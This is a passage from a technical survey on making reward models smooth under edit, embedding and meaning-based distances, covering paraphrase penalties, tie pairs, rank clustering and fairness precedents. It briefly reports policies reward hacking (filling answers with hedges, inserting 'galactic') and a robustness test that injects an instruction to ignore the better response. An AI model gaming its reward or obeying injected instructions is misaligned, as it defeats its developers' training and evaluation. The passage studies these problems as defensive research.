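A weight of 0.1 removed over 99% of the mean squared step with almost no loss of accuracy, presumably because most of it was noise. A weight of 10 lowered accuracy by 5 points, which suggests that the penalty had begun to suppress steps that mattered. With both penalties at small weights, accuracy reached 84.7% on first halves and stayed at 92.5% on full responses. A reward model trained this way still made useful jumps. For example, when a list of Fibonacci numbers contained 10 in place of 8, its score dropped sharply at the error.

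The mean squared step can be small even when one step is large. In a 300-token response, a single step of 4 adds only about 0.05 to the mean. The policy trains on the score at the end-of-response token, and Nikulkov found that the score often jumps there, since until then the response could still add something right or wrong.

Prefix smoothness also only weakly limits how much the score can change when an edit comes before the end of a response. Suppose two 200-token responses differ only in their first token. Their edit distance is 1, but turning one into the other by removing and appending tokens only at the end takes 200 removals and 200 additions. Even if each step changed the score by at most 0.1, the two scores could differ by as much as 40.

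On the part of RewardBench 2 where several answers are equally right, reward models trained with the method beat ordinarily trained ones for three of six base models and lost for the other three. In reinforcement learning, the method's main benefit was a 27% cut in peak memory, because the reward model could also predict the final score during generation, which normally requires a separate network. A language model judge rated the resulting policy better in 33.7% of comparisons and the ordinary one better in 34.3%. Nikulkov did not measure reward hacking.

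## Semantic equivalence

Edit distance and many sentence encoders can place a text closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. A distance based on semantic equivalence avoids this because, by definition, paraphrases are at distance zero. No program can compute this distance exactly, so developers generate paraphrases and train the reward model to score them alike.

### A distance of zero between paraphrases

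The simplest version has only two values:

d(y, y′) = 0 if y and y′ have the same meaning, and 1 otherwise

Under the Lipschitz condition, responses with the same meaning must get exactly the same score, and the scores of any other two may differ by up to L. In the battery example, the original answer and its paraphrase are at distance 0 from each other, and both are at distance 1 from the negation. If the developer also decides that the misspelling and the added compliment don't change the meaning, every tie pair is at distance 0 and every contrast pair is at distance 1. The distance then passes the test of fit for any tolerance, and an L of 2 allows the required gap of 2.

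However, this distance is coarse. An answer that adds a minor detail and one that gives the opposite advice are both at distance 1 from the original. The constraint therefore does little to limit rewards for needless changes of meaning. It would not have stopped Baldo and colleagues' policy from putting "galactic" into its stories, since a galactic story differs in meaning from an ordinary one.

The triangle inequality also requires sameness of meaning to be transitive. If y has the same meaning as y′, and y′ has the same meaning as y″, then d(y, y″) is at most 0 + 0, so y and y″ must have the same meaning too. Exact sameness of meaning satisfies this requirement, but the methods for judging it in practice often violate it.

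### Penalising score differences between paraphrases

*reWordBench* approximates the constraint with an extra term in the training loss. Its training data contain a human rating s for each response instead of preference pairs, so the first term is a squared error:

loss = average of (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

Here ỹ is a paraphrase of the response y, written by the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and α is 10. With this weight, a difference of 0.5 between the scores of y and ỹ adds as much to the loss as missing the human rating by 1.6. A developer with preference pairs could add the same second term to the Bradley-Terry loss.

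The penalty controls an average over sampled paraphrases. If the squared difference averages 0.01, every pair might differ by 0.1, or one pair in 10,000 might differ by 10 while the rest agree exactly. The Lipschitz condition forbids both cases, but the penalty is the same in each, and a policy that produces millions of responses has a good chance of finding one of the rare pairs.

To measure robustness, the researchers applied 28 transformations to the items of RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to give the better of two responses a higher score. Some transformations follow fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks around the text. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors, machine paraphrases and translation into Spanish and back. The rest target particular subjects, such as renaming the variables in a program. Because quotation marks might justify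 a slightly lower score, the modified test checks whether the model still ranks the two responses the same way when both are changed alike, not whether each score stays the same.

Leading reward models did badly on transformed inputs. In RewardBench's mathematics items, correct answers always appear in one format and wrong answers in another. Swapping the formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The model that ranked first among seven on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

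The paraphrase penalty helped, though not everywhere:

| Category | Accuracy on original items, standard → penalised | Accuracy on transformed items | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 |

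The drop is the difference between two accuracies, so a reward model can reduce it by getting worse on the original items. On Chat, lower accuracy on those items accounts for 3.1 points of the 7.4-point reduction. On Safety, it accounts for the whole reduction, since the penalised model was less accurate on both original and transformed items. The researchers suggest this happened because the training data contained no safety examples, but the data contained no code or arithmetic either, and accuracy on transformed Reasoning items still rose.

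Part of the benefit came from having more data, and the rest came from the explicit penalty. When the researchers added the paraphrases as ordinary training examples with the original's rating, the drop shrank to 12.2 points on Chat and 12.9 on Chat Hard.

On items that differed only by paraphrasing, the penalty reduced the drop in accuracy from 5.0 to 1.4 points on Chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 on Safety, but barely changed it on Chat Hard (6.6 to 6.4) and slightly increased it on Reasoning (4.9 to 5.5). Surprisingly, most of the improvement came from transformations that the reward model had never trained on. One of them places the better response before the prompt and adds an instruction to ignore it. This reduced the standard model's accuracy from 85.5% to 28.2%, far below chance. Accuracy on these items was 65.8% with α = 10 and 72.0% with α = 20, but at α = 20 accuracy on the originals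 fell to 80.2%.

This transfer seems to conflict with Tamber and colleagues' finding that paraphrase training gave little protection against string edits. A likely explanation is that the 28 transformations are fixed in advance rather than found by searching for a particular reward model's weaknesses. *reWordBench* itself predicts larger drops under targeted changes.

The researchers also used the reward models to select the highest-scoring of 64 responses that a language model wrote to each prompt. In a second test, they trained the language model on the selected responses. Two other language models judged the results and preferred those from the penalised reward model in up to 59% of cases. One judge had also written the paraphrases, but the other, from a different developer, favoured the penalised model too. Neither test involved reinforcement learning or co-training, in which a policy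 can search much harder for errors in the reward model.

### Adding pairs that should differ

A penalty on paraphrases only pushes scores together, which may be why accuracy on the original items fell. Crome, the method of Srivastava and colleagues, trains on both tie pairs and contrast pairs. The average accuracy of their Bradley-Terry reward model, built on Gemma-2-9B, rose from 79.1% to 85.5% on the original RewardBench items. Safety improved most, from 69.3% to 84.1%, and Chat was the only category that got worse, falling from 97.3% to 96.3%.

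They also rebuilt the rewording benchmark, which was not yet public, and tested a version of Crome that compares two responses directly. It beat RRM, an earlier data-augmentation method, on 21 of 23 transformations. But rewording still reduced its accuracy by 19.8% relative to the original items, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Most of Crome's advantage therefore came from higher accuracy in general, with only a small gain in stability.

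Of the kinds of tie pair, two answers paired with an unrelated question gave the highest accuracy on the original items. Another kind gave better robustness to rewording. A language model rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping the worse answer's style, and the rewritten answer and the better one were treated as tied. These pairs train the reward model to ignore style differences found between real answers, which may differ from those a paraphrasing model introduces.

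When each reward model was used to select the best of 32 responses, GPT-4 rated Crome's selection better in 45% of cases and the ordinary reward model's better in 22%, with the rest tied. This result can't be compared with the 59%, because the two experiments used different models, data and judges.

### Who decides that two texts are equivalent

Every method so far needs some way to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. *reWordBench* relies on its paraphrasing model for this, since the penalty applies to whatever that model writes. *reWordBench* checked samples of the paraphrases by hand and found them reasonable. But if a paraphrase drops a "not" or a condition, the penalty trains the reward model to ignore the change.

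A developer can filter paraphrases with an entailment test. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) treats two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, given the question. The question matters because "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" are the same answer to "Who developed relativity?" but not the same statement on their own. The paper used a small language model, whose judgments matched manual labels in 92.7% of cases on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

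Those were mostly short factual answers. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) tested a related skill on longer texts, deciding whether an article supports a summary of it. Large language models agreed with human annotators in 70% to 74% of cases. Two of the strongest models agreed with each other in 89% of cases, more often than the annotators agreed among themselves (73%). A second model's agreement is therefore weak evidence that a judgment is right, because both models may rely on the same cues. A smaller model trained for the task correlated better with the annotators.

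Requiring entailment in both directions is also strict, because a shorter answer does not entail a longer one that adds a harmless detail. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) argues that two answers should count as equivalent when they share the relevant information. Applying this criterion to a reward model requires deciding which details affect an answer's merit, and logic alone is not enough to decide that.

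A filter that needs less compute accepts any pair whose embeddings are similar enough. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) grouped answers from GPT-4o-mini by embedding similarity and by entailment, and compared the groups with a human annotator's. The two methods did about equally well on most measures. But a filter for tie pairs has to reject pairs in which a word or two reverses the meaning, and sentence encoders are weak at detecting such reversals.

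*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows that a loose similarity threshold can admit changes in meaning. It examines two programs that fool text classifiers by swapping words for supposed synonyms, with similarity thresholds meant to preserve the meaning. One set of swaps turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". People rated whether the meaning had survived on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant they agreed that it had. The average ratings for the two programs were 3.28 and 2.70.

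The researchers had to raise the threshold for sentence similarity to a cosine of 0.98 to match human judgment. With this and other stricter checks, the share of successful attacks fell from over 80% to under 20%. Most of the apparent robustness failures had involved a change of meaning or a grammatical error. Training on the loosely filtered examples also lowered a classifier's accuracy, while training on the strictly filtered ones did not. *reWordBench* uses the same sentence encoder with a threshold of only 0.7 for three of its transformations, so some of those items may have changed in meaning.

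### Chains of paraphrases

Small errors of equivalence add up. If a reward model scores each paraphrase within 0.5 of the text it came from, ten successive paraphrases can move the score by 5. This is harmless if each paraphrase preserves the text's merit, because the developer can tighten the tolerance, but the meaning also drifts with successive paraphrases.

In an example from *Pushing Paraphrase Away from Original Sentence* (2021), a program repeatedly paraphrased a question about why the Indian prime minister scrapped the 500 and 1,000 rupee notes. By round 5, the question had become what you think of the decision, and by round 11, whether it was right or wrong. By round 14, it had become what the advantages of banning the notes are, and a good answer to the original question would be a poor answer to this one.

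Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had language models translate texts into another language and back up to 100 times. One news item originally described a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell off the vehicle and wrecked a passing car. After 10 rounds through Thai, in the story, a bus had been fined, and after 100, a small car had received compensation for colliding with a large rock. With the same model, news stories lost factual accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Lower randomness and a prompt demanding faithfulness reduced the drift but did not stop it.

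Not every paraphrase chain drifts. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), most models kept their paraphrases about as similar to the original after many rounds as after the first few, and tended to alternate between two versions. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some chains drift and others enter short cycles. A model that alternates between two wordings keeps the meaning fairly stable, but it gives the reward model little variety to train on, and the policy may use many other wordings.

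If a developer requires paraphrases to have exactly equal scores, the scores can't drift gradually along a chain of paraphrases. But the triangle inequality then puts every text in the chain into one class, so a single pair wrongly judged to be paraphrases merges two classes that should be separate. If each judgment is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of ten judgments contains at least one error about 40% of the time.

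Common methods of grouping texts have this weakness. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) links two answers if each entails the other with enough confidence, and treats all answers connected by any series of links as equivalent. *Semantic Uncertainty* compares a new answer with only one member of each class, on the grounds that equivalence is transitive. This saves time, but the result can depend on which member represents the class.

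The developer can instead require every pair in a class to pass the test, or compare each paraphrase with one fixed original. With a tolerance of 0.5 around the original, no two paraphrases can differ by more than 1, however many there are. The penalty in *reWordBench* takes the second approach, but it covers only the originals in the training data, and a policy can start from any text.

### A precedent in fairness research

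Researchers on fairness met the same problem earlier, with people in place of texts. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a classifier should treat similar individuals similarly, and expressed this as a Lipschitz condition:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) gives the probabilities of each outcome for person x, D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and d is the distance between the two people for the task. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. A company can otherwise pursue its own interests, and it can find the best classifier that satisfies the condition by solving a linear program.

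The mathematics does not determine the distance d. Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to such a distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. They did not want the company to choose it, because the company could then declare the people it wants to treat differently to be far apart. The developer of a reward model is similarly tempted to call two responses different in meaning whenever the model scores them differently.

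Their definition does not require the triangle inequality, but this does not solve the problem with chains, because score differences obey the inequality anyway. If d(a, b) and d(b, c) are both 0, a must have the same score as b, and b the same score as c. The scores of a and c must then be equal, even if the developer has set d(a, c) to 5.

Dwork and colleagues also suggested getting the distances between some pairs of people from a panel of experts, and asked how many questions this would take. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that a sample of distances cannot guarantee the condition for every pair of people. Likewise, the penalty on sampled paraphrases cannot guarantee that the reward model satisfies a Lipschitz condition for every pair of texts.

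Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, studied classifiers that flag toxic comments. They changed the demographic group that a comment mentioned, which plainly changed its meaning, and asked members of the public whether a moderator should treat the two comments alike. Nine people judged each of 720 pairs. The majority said yes for 94% to 98% of pairs, depending on how the researchers had made the pairs, but only 83% to 86% of individual answers were yes.

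Some exceptions would be hard to foresee. People often rejected pairing "You boys don't go fishing when you go on those vacations, do you?" with the same question addressed to "You Hindus", apparently because the second can sound mocking. A rule that swaps words from a list would have made these a tie pair.

The researchers then trained a model on 5,490 labelled pairs to predict the judgments. Its accuracy, averaged over pairs that deserve equal treatment and pairs that don't, was at most 66.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Noisy labels were one reason the accuracy was low. The researchers took 500 pairs that both a person and the model had marked as deserving equal treatment, choosing the ones the model was least certain about, and collected two more opinions on each. The majority opinion reversed the original label for 47% of them.

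Consistency learned from a single source of paraphrases may carry over only partly to others. A classifier trained on word swaps from a short list treated 98.3% of such pairs alike, but only 86.3% of pairs in which a language model had rewritten the text more freely. Without this training, the figure for the freely rewritten pairs was 76.7%.

### Equal meaning and equal merit

The question Dorner and colleagues asked is also the better one for a reward model, because two texts can have the same meaning but different merit, as a correctly spelt and a misspelt answer do in a spelling lesson. Morris and colleagues give an example from classification, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer if the task is to tell modern from early modern English.

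Two texts can also have equal merit but different meanings. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) uses the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Novak Djokovic won the men's singles and Robert Farah the men's doubles, so both names are correct. Skywork V1, a leading reward model, scored them −1.3 and −19.3. Jack Sock, who won no title there that year, scored −18.8, slightly above Farah.

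No paraphrase penalty would fix this, because "Novak Djokovic" is not a paraphrase of "Robert Farah". The scores also affect what a policy learns. Suppose the policy answers with five of the correct names, which scored −1.3, −1.7, −8.2, −15.4 and −19.3. The average is −9.2, so the update pushes the policy towards Djokovic and away from Farah, although all five answers are equally good.

Viswanathan and colleagues measure the two kinds of error separately, with a tolerance ε:

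- Discriminative ability is the probability that r(a) > r(b) + ε when a is better than b.
- Specificity is the probability that |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε when a and b are equally good.

Discriminative ability is the share of contrast pairs that a reward model gets right, and specificity is the share of tie pairs it gets right. On the Wimbledon prompt with ε = 3, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 83% and a specificity of 25%.

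Ordinary accuracy tests can miss low specificity entirely. Suppose merit comes in whole steps, each step raises the score by 1, and the reward model adds an error drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5. The model then never ranks a worse response above a better one. But the probability that two equally good responses score within ε of each other is ε(2 − ε), which is 19% for ε = 0.1. A larger ε raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability, and the average of the two cannot exceed 5/6 in this example. Rounding the scores to whole steps, with correctly placed boundaries, raises both to 100%.

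### Replacing scores with ranks

In practice, nobody knows where the boundaries are. The method of Viswanathan and colleagues estimates them for each group of responses to a prompt:

1. Score each response four times, switching off a random 2% of the reward model's internal units each time, and use the spread of the four scores as a measure of uncertainty.
2. For each pair of responses, calculate the probability that their true scores differ by less than a chosen amount Δ.
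3. Put responses into clusters so that this probability is high for every pair within a cluster.
4. Give each cluster its rank as the reward, so that all its members receive the same whole number.

Requiring every pair to pass prevents long chains from merging, but it can separate close responses. Suppose three responses score 0, 5 and 11, Δ is 10 and the uncertainty is small. The first two form a cluster. The third can't join because it is 11 away from the first. It therefore gets a different rank from the second, although they are only 6 apart.

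The researchers tested the method on the part of RewardBench 2 where several answers are equally right. For each prompt, they set ε to 10% of the spread of scores. The last column gives the share of prompts on which every right answer scored above every wrong one.

| Reward model | Specificity, raw → clustered | Discriminative ability | All right answers above all wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.2% → 97.4% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
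| Skywork V2 | 45.2% → 50.4% | 98.1% → 96.0% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
| GRM | 41.4% → 78.5% | 97.0% → 82.6% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 35.4% → 56.0% | 93.3% → 85.4% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

Specificity rose for all four reward models. But as the last column shows, on many prompts the method put at least one wrong answer into the same cluster as a right one, and the policy then gets no more reward for the right answer than for the wrong one.

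Clustering is not a smoothness constraint, because it makes the reward constant within a cluster and lets it jump by a whole rank at the edge. Two responses with nearly the same raw score can therefore end up further apart than before. Clustering also discards the size of large gaps. Like the paraphrase constraint, it requires some differences in score to be exactly zero, but it infers which ones from the reward model's own scores and uncertainty. If those scores are wrong and the uncertainty is low, as may be the case for Djokovic and Farah, clustering keeps the error.

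Clustering rewards reduced reward hacking in an experiment where the reward model had a known flaw. The researchers trained the reward model on a mixture in which 80% of the pairs rewarded following instructions and 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores first improved at following instructions, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges. A policy trained on the clustered rewards hedged much less and kept following instructions.

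The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the four real reward models, on three tests that a program can grade and with two strengths of KL penalty. Clustering improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and never worsened it by that much. It slowed training by about 15%.

In some of these cases, training still lowered the policy's score, but clustering made the drop smaller. The policy scored 47.2% on the MATH test before training. With GRM and a weak KL penalty, its score fell to 39.5% after training on raw scores and to 45.9% after training on clustered rewards. The claim that clustering never did worse also depends on how much the runs varied. With Skywork V2 and a strong KL penalty, the average on MATH was 51.6% with raw scores and 33.4% with clustered ones, because one of the three clustered runs collapsed. The difference did not count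 as a loss because the standard deviation was 28 points.

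## Why smoothness under one distance leaves sharpness under another

A Lipschitz constant is defined relative to a particular distance. If a developer limits a reward model to a change of 2 per word edit, its constant under a sentence encoder's distance may be in the hundreds, and it may have no finite constant under a distance based on meaning. How much of the guarantee carries over from one distance to another depends on the largest ratio of the first to the second.

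### The comparison rule

Suppose that d₁ and d₂ are two distances, and that some number c satisfies d₁(y, y′) ≤ c · d₂(y, y′) for every two responses. If a reward model has a Lipschitz constant of at most L under d₁, then

|r(y) − r(y′)| ≤ L · d₁(y, y′) ≤ cL · d₂(y, y′)

The first inequality is the Lipschitz condition under d₁, and the second is the assumption multiplied by L. The Lipschitz constant under d₂ is therefore at most cL.

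Converting a guarantee from d₂ back to d₁ takes a second number, c′, with d₂ ≤ c′ · d₁. Mathematicians call the product of the smallest c and the smallest c′ the distortion. It is the factor by which a guarantee weakens when converted from one distance to the other and back, and it doesn't depend on the units of either distance.

In the edit-distance certificates of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, M(E) is a value of c that limits how far one character edit can move a text under the ERP distance. They also derive a smaller c for edits to a particular text, because a substitution can replace only characters that the text contains. In the other direction, substituting between the two characters with the closest vectors moves the sequence by no more than the gap between those vectors. If M(E) is 2 and that gap is 0.01, c′ is at least 100 and the distortion is at least 200.

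If responses have a maximum length, a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many of them. So as long as d₂ is above zero for every pair that d₁ separates, d₁/d₂ has a finite maximum, c. But c is set by the worst pair and can be large. Two 500-word responses with no words in common are 500 word edits apart, while an encoder that scales its vectors to length 1 puts them at most 2 apart, so c is at least 250. A limit of L = 0.5 per word edit then becomes a limit of at least 125 per unit of encoder distance, which would let the rewards of two texts 0.6 apart differ by 75.

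Short texts can cause the same problem. The closest harmful edit in Frias's audit had a cosine of 0.9997 with the original, a distance of 0.024. It changed at least one word, so c is at least 41 for that pair.

A better encoder can't remove the problem entirely. Khot and Naor proved in *Nonembeddability theorems via Fourier analysis* that any way of turning strings of n zeros and ones into vectors must distort edit distance by a factor that grows at least roughly as fast as √(log n). This holds whether the distance between vectors is the sum of absolute differences or the ordinary Euclidean distance. The growth is slow, and the theorem doesn't give a figure for a response of any particular length.

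No constant c satisfies d₁ ≤ c · d₂ for all pairs if d₂ is zero for two texts that d₁ separates. In the battery example, answer A ("It is safe to charge this battery overnight") and its paraphrase C are 11 word edits apart but at distance zero in meaning, so c would have to satisfy 11 ≤ c · 0. A reward model with a constant of 0.1 per word edit can score A and C 1.1 apart, which violates the smoothness condition under the meaning distance for every L. An encoder that cuts off its input after 512 tokens also creates such pairs, because it gives the same vector to two responses that differ only after that point.

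A smoothness bound under the meaning-based distance also holds under word edits, with the same constant. The two-valued distance based on meaning is never more than 1, and two different texts are always at least one edit apart, so c = 1. A reward model that satisfied the condition on meaning with L = 2 would therefore also change by at most 2 per word edit.

### How far measured distances disagree

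*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* compared programs that fool text classifiers by making small changes. Two of the programs each changed about 15 characters per news article on average. The average cosine with the original was 0.97 after one program's changes and 0.65 after the other's. These cosines correspond to encoder distances of about 0.24 and 0.84, which differ by a factor of more than three even though the edit distances were similar.

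*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) also trained BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative while resisting one kind of change at a time.

| Training | Accuracy | Character attacks that succeed | Word attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| Against character edits | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| Against word swaps | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

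Training against character edits gave no protection against word swaps. One likely reason is that this training covered only a single character edit, while the word attack changed about 17 characters in a typical review. Training against word swaps seemed to make character attacks slightly more successful, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The classifiers were trained on examples, without a Lipschitz constraint, so the figures illustrate the mismatch but don't measure c.

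### The battery answers under three distances

Answer A is one word edit from its negation B, 11 from its paraphrase C, one from the misspelt version D, and two from E, which adds "Great question!" at the front. For the rewards of A and B to differ by the required 2, L must be at least 2 per word edit, which lets the rewards of A and C differ by as much as 22. Keeping A and C within the tolerance of 0.5 requires L to be at most 0.5/11, which limits the difference between A and B to 0.045. The reward model would then predict that at most about 51% of people prefer the true answer.

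For a sentence encoder, Cao's polar bear headline can stand in for A. In one encoder, the headline had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with its negation and 0.82 with its paraphrase, which gives distances of 0.35 and 0.60. The distance of 0.35 is plausible for other texts too, because *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" to a phrase moved its vector by 31% of the vector's length in a model that matches text with images. The encoder distances for D and E below, 0.15 and 0.40, are invented for illustration. The distance based on meaning assumes that the developer counts C, D and E as equivalent to A.

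| Distance | Tie pair | Distance between them | Largest difference if A and B may differ by 2 | Largest gap between A and B if the tie pair may differ by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word edits (A to B: 1) | A and C | 11 | 22 | 0.045 |
| | A and D | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| | A and E | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Sentence encoder (A to B: 0.35) | A and C | 0.60 | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| | A and D | 0.15 | 0.87 | 1.2 |
| | A and E | 0.40 | 2.3 | 0.43 |
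| Meaning (A to B: 1) | A and C, D or E | 0 | 0 | no limit from the tie |

Suppose a reward model scores A, C, D and E at 2 and B at 0. Under the distance based on meaning, these scores have a constant of 2 and every tie is exact. Under word edits, the same scores change by 2 with a single edit. Suppose another reward model scores A at 2, B at 1.5 and C at −3. Over these three answers, its score never changes by more than 0.5 per word edit, yet it scores the true paraphrase, C, far below the false answer, B.

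Frias's texts show the same pattern as the battery answers. Instructions and their natural reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words, while instructions and faithful restatements shared about 6%.

### One token at the front

Two distances can also differ on a change unrelated to meaning. Adding one token to the front of a 400-token response gives an edit distance of 1. But it shifts every row of the embedding matrix, so the norm on token embeddings compares each old token with its neighbour. If two rows typically differ by 1, the embedding distance is about √400 = 20.

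To keep the extra token from changing the score by more than 0.5, a developer would need L = 0.025. But replacing "safe" with "unsafe" changes only one row, so if that row moves by 1, the score can change by at most 0.025.

The distance also depends on where the token is added. It is about 14 if the token goes in the middle of the response and 1 if it goes at the end. In the battery example, the compliment in E counts as a larger change to A than the "not" in B. With one token per word and a difference of 1 in every changed row, the compliment moves A by √10, or 3.2, and the "not" moves it by √7, or 2.6, because two words match before the shift begins.

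The ERP distance fixes this by aligning the two sequences. If the inserted vector has length 1, it adds 1 to the distance. The other 400 vectors match and add nothing, so the total is 1 instead of 20, wherever the vector is inserted.

The two distances also add up substitutions differently. If 400 tokens each change by 1 and no other alignment gives a smaller total, the ERP distance is 400, while the position-by-position norm is again 20. The ERP distance is 20 times smaller for the insertion and 20 times larger for the substitutions, so the distortion between them is at least 400.

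Other ways of measuring embeddings lose even more. Some verification methods enclose all permitted texts in a box by recording the lowest and highest value that each entry of the embedding matrix can take. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that if one substitution may occur anywhere, the box has to allow every token at every position, so it contains every text of that length. A guarantee for the whole box would therefore have to cover 400 substitutions at once, even though only one is permitted.

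A developer could instead convert each text into a new string on which position-by-position comparison works better. *On Estimating Edit Distance* (2018) describes a randomised conversion whose distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits between two texts, not with their length, so it works best for texts that are close. But this bound is only guaranteed to hold with probability at least 2/3, so the conversion can't support a guarantee for every pair.

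None of these repairs distinguishes a negation from a harmless insertion. After alignment, the distance between A and A with "not" added is the length of the vector for "not", and adding any other word with a vector of the same length gives the same distance.

### Imposing two constraints at once

Since each distance misses something, a developer may want to impose both constraints, with a constant L₁ under d₁ and a constant L₂ under d₂. The score difference between any two texts then cannot exceed the smaller of L₁ · d₁ and L₂ · d₂. The limit can be even lower, because the constraints also apply between each of the two texts and any intermediate text.

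Take any chain of texts z₀, z₁, …, z_k that starts at y and ends at y′. As with single edits, the differences along the chain add up, so

|r(y) − r(y′)| ≤ Σ min(L₁ · d₁(zᵢ₋₁, zᵢ), L₂ · d₂(zᵢ₋₁, zᵢ))

Any chain of texts from y to another text limits how much their rewards can differ. Each step adds the smaller of the two reward changes that the constraints allow, and the chain with the smallest total gives the strictest limit. The two constraints imply no stricter limit, because a reward model that scored each text by its smallest total from y would satisfy both and reach the limit exactly.

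A single mistake can spread through chains. Suppose the battery example also includes a false answer, F, "Leaving this battery on charge all night is dangerous", which is 8 word edits from A and 10 from E. Suppose too that the encoder wrongly places A and F only 0.02 apart, and places E and F 0.42 apart. The developer allows 0.5 per word edit and 5 per unit of encoder distance.

Either constraint alone allows the required gap of 2 between the scores of E and F, because the word-edit constraint permits a difference of 5 and the encoder constraint permits 2.1. Together, the two constraints limit the difference to 1.1. E and A are two word edits apart, so their scores can differ by at most 1, and the encoder constraint lets the scores of A and F differ by at most 0.1.

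The damage reaches every text near A or F. After k word edits in total to A and F, the scores of the two resulting texts can differ by at most 0.5k + 0.1, so a gap of 2 requires at least four edits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, about 400,000 texts differ from the eight-word answer A by one substitution. Most are nonsense, but all must score within 0.6 of F. The triangle inequality for the encoder's distance alone would spread the mistake to texts that the encoder places close to A. Word edits also spread it to texts such as E, which the encoder places farther away.

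Exact ties have a similar effect. Suppose a developer lets scores differ by up to 0.25 per word edit and also requires paraphrases to have equal scores. B and C are 11 edits apart, so the edit limit alone would let their scores differ by 2.75. But C is a paraphrase of A, so the two must score the same, and A is one edit from B. B and C can therefore differ by only 0.25.

Mathematicians call the resulting distance a quotient metric. Khot and Naor define it by merging points into classes, taking the smallest distance between members of each pair of classes, and then finding the shortest path between classes. A true answer and a false answer can usually be worded so that they differ by a single "not". Under the quotient metric, every paraphrase of the true answer is then one edit away from every paraphrase of the false one.

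To keep a gap of 2 between B and the true answers, the developer would have to let the score change by at least 2 per word edit. By the comparison rule, a reward model that satisfies the two-valued condition on meaning with L = 2 already meets that limit. The constraint on word edits is therefore either redundant or too strict for B. It could still help if the developer enforces the condition on meaning only for sampled paraphrases, because it may then limit score changes that the samples miss.

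### Adding distances or taking the larger one

A developer can also impose a single constraint that uses a merged distance, either the sum L₁ · d₁ + L₂ · d₂ or the larger of the two terms. Both satisfy the triangle inequality, so chains of texts can't lower the limit any further. The table uses the same constants as before.

| Pair | Word edits | Encoder | Both constraints, at most | Larger term | Sum |
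|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and F (contrast) | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| E and F (contrast) | 5 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| A and B (contrast) | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| A and C (tie) | 5.5 | 3 | 3 | 5.5 | 8.5 |

Under a merged distance, two texts are close only if they are close under both original distances. The mistaken near-tie between A and F therefore does no harm, because word edits still separate them. However, merging weakens the limit on tie pairs. The rewards for A and C may differ by up to 5.5 using the larger term or 8.5 using the sum, whereas imposing both constraints allowed at most 3. The choice between the sum and the larger term matters less. The sum is never more than twice the larger term, so by the comparison rule the distortion between them is at most 2.

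Research on fairness offers a reason to prefer the larger term to the sum. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, uses the Lipschitz condition of Dwork and colleagues and assumes that a fair-minded judge knows the true distances between people. A classifier that satisfies the condition under an underestimate of these distances also satisfies it under the true ones, while an overestimate can let it treat two people too differently. If several distances are all underestimates, the largest of them is too, but their sum may not be. For example, if the true distance is 3 and the estimates are 2 and 2.5, the larger estimate is still below 3, but the sum is 4.5.

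Ilvento's method for constructing underestimates of distance would also work for responses. The judge states how far each response is from a reference response, and the estimated distance between two responses is the difference between those two numbers. In the bridge example, readers put B 5 away from A and C 1 away from A. With A as the reference, the estimated distance between B and C is 4, less than the 5 that readers gave them directly. With B as the reference, A and C are both 5 away, so their estimated distance is 0, although readers put them 1 apart. Taking the largest estimate over several references reduces the underestimation.

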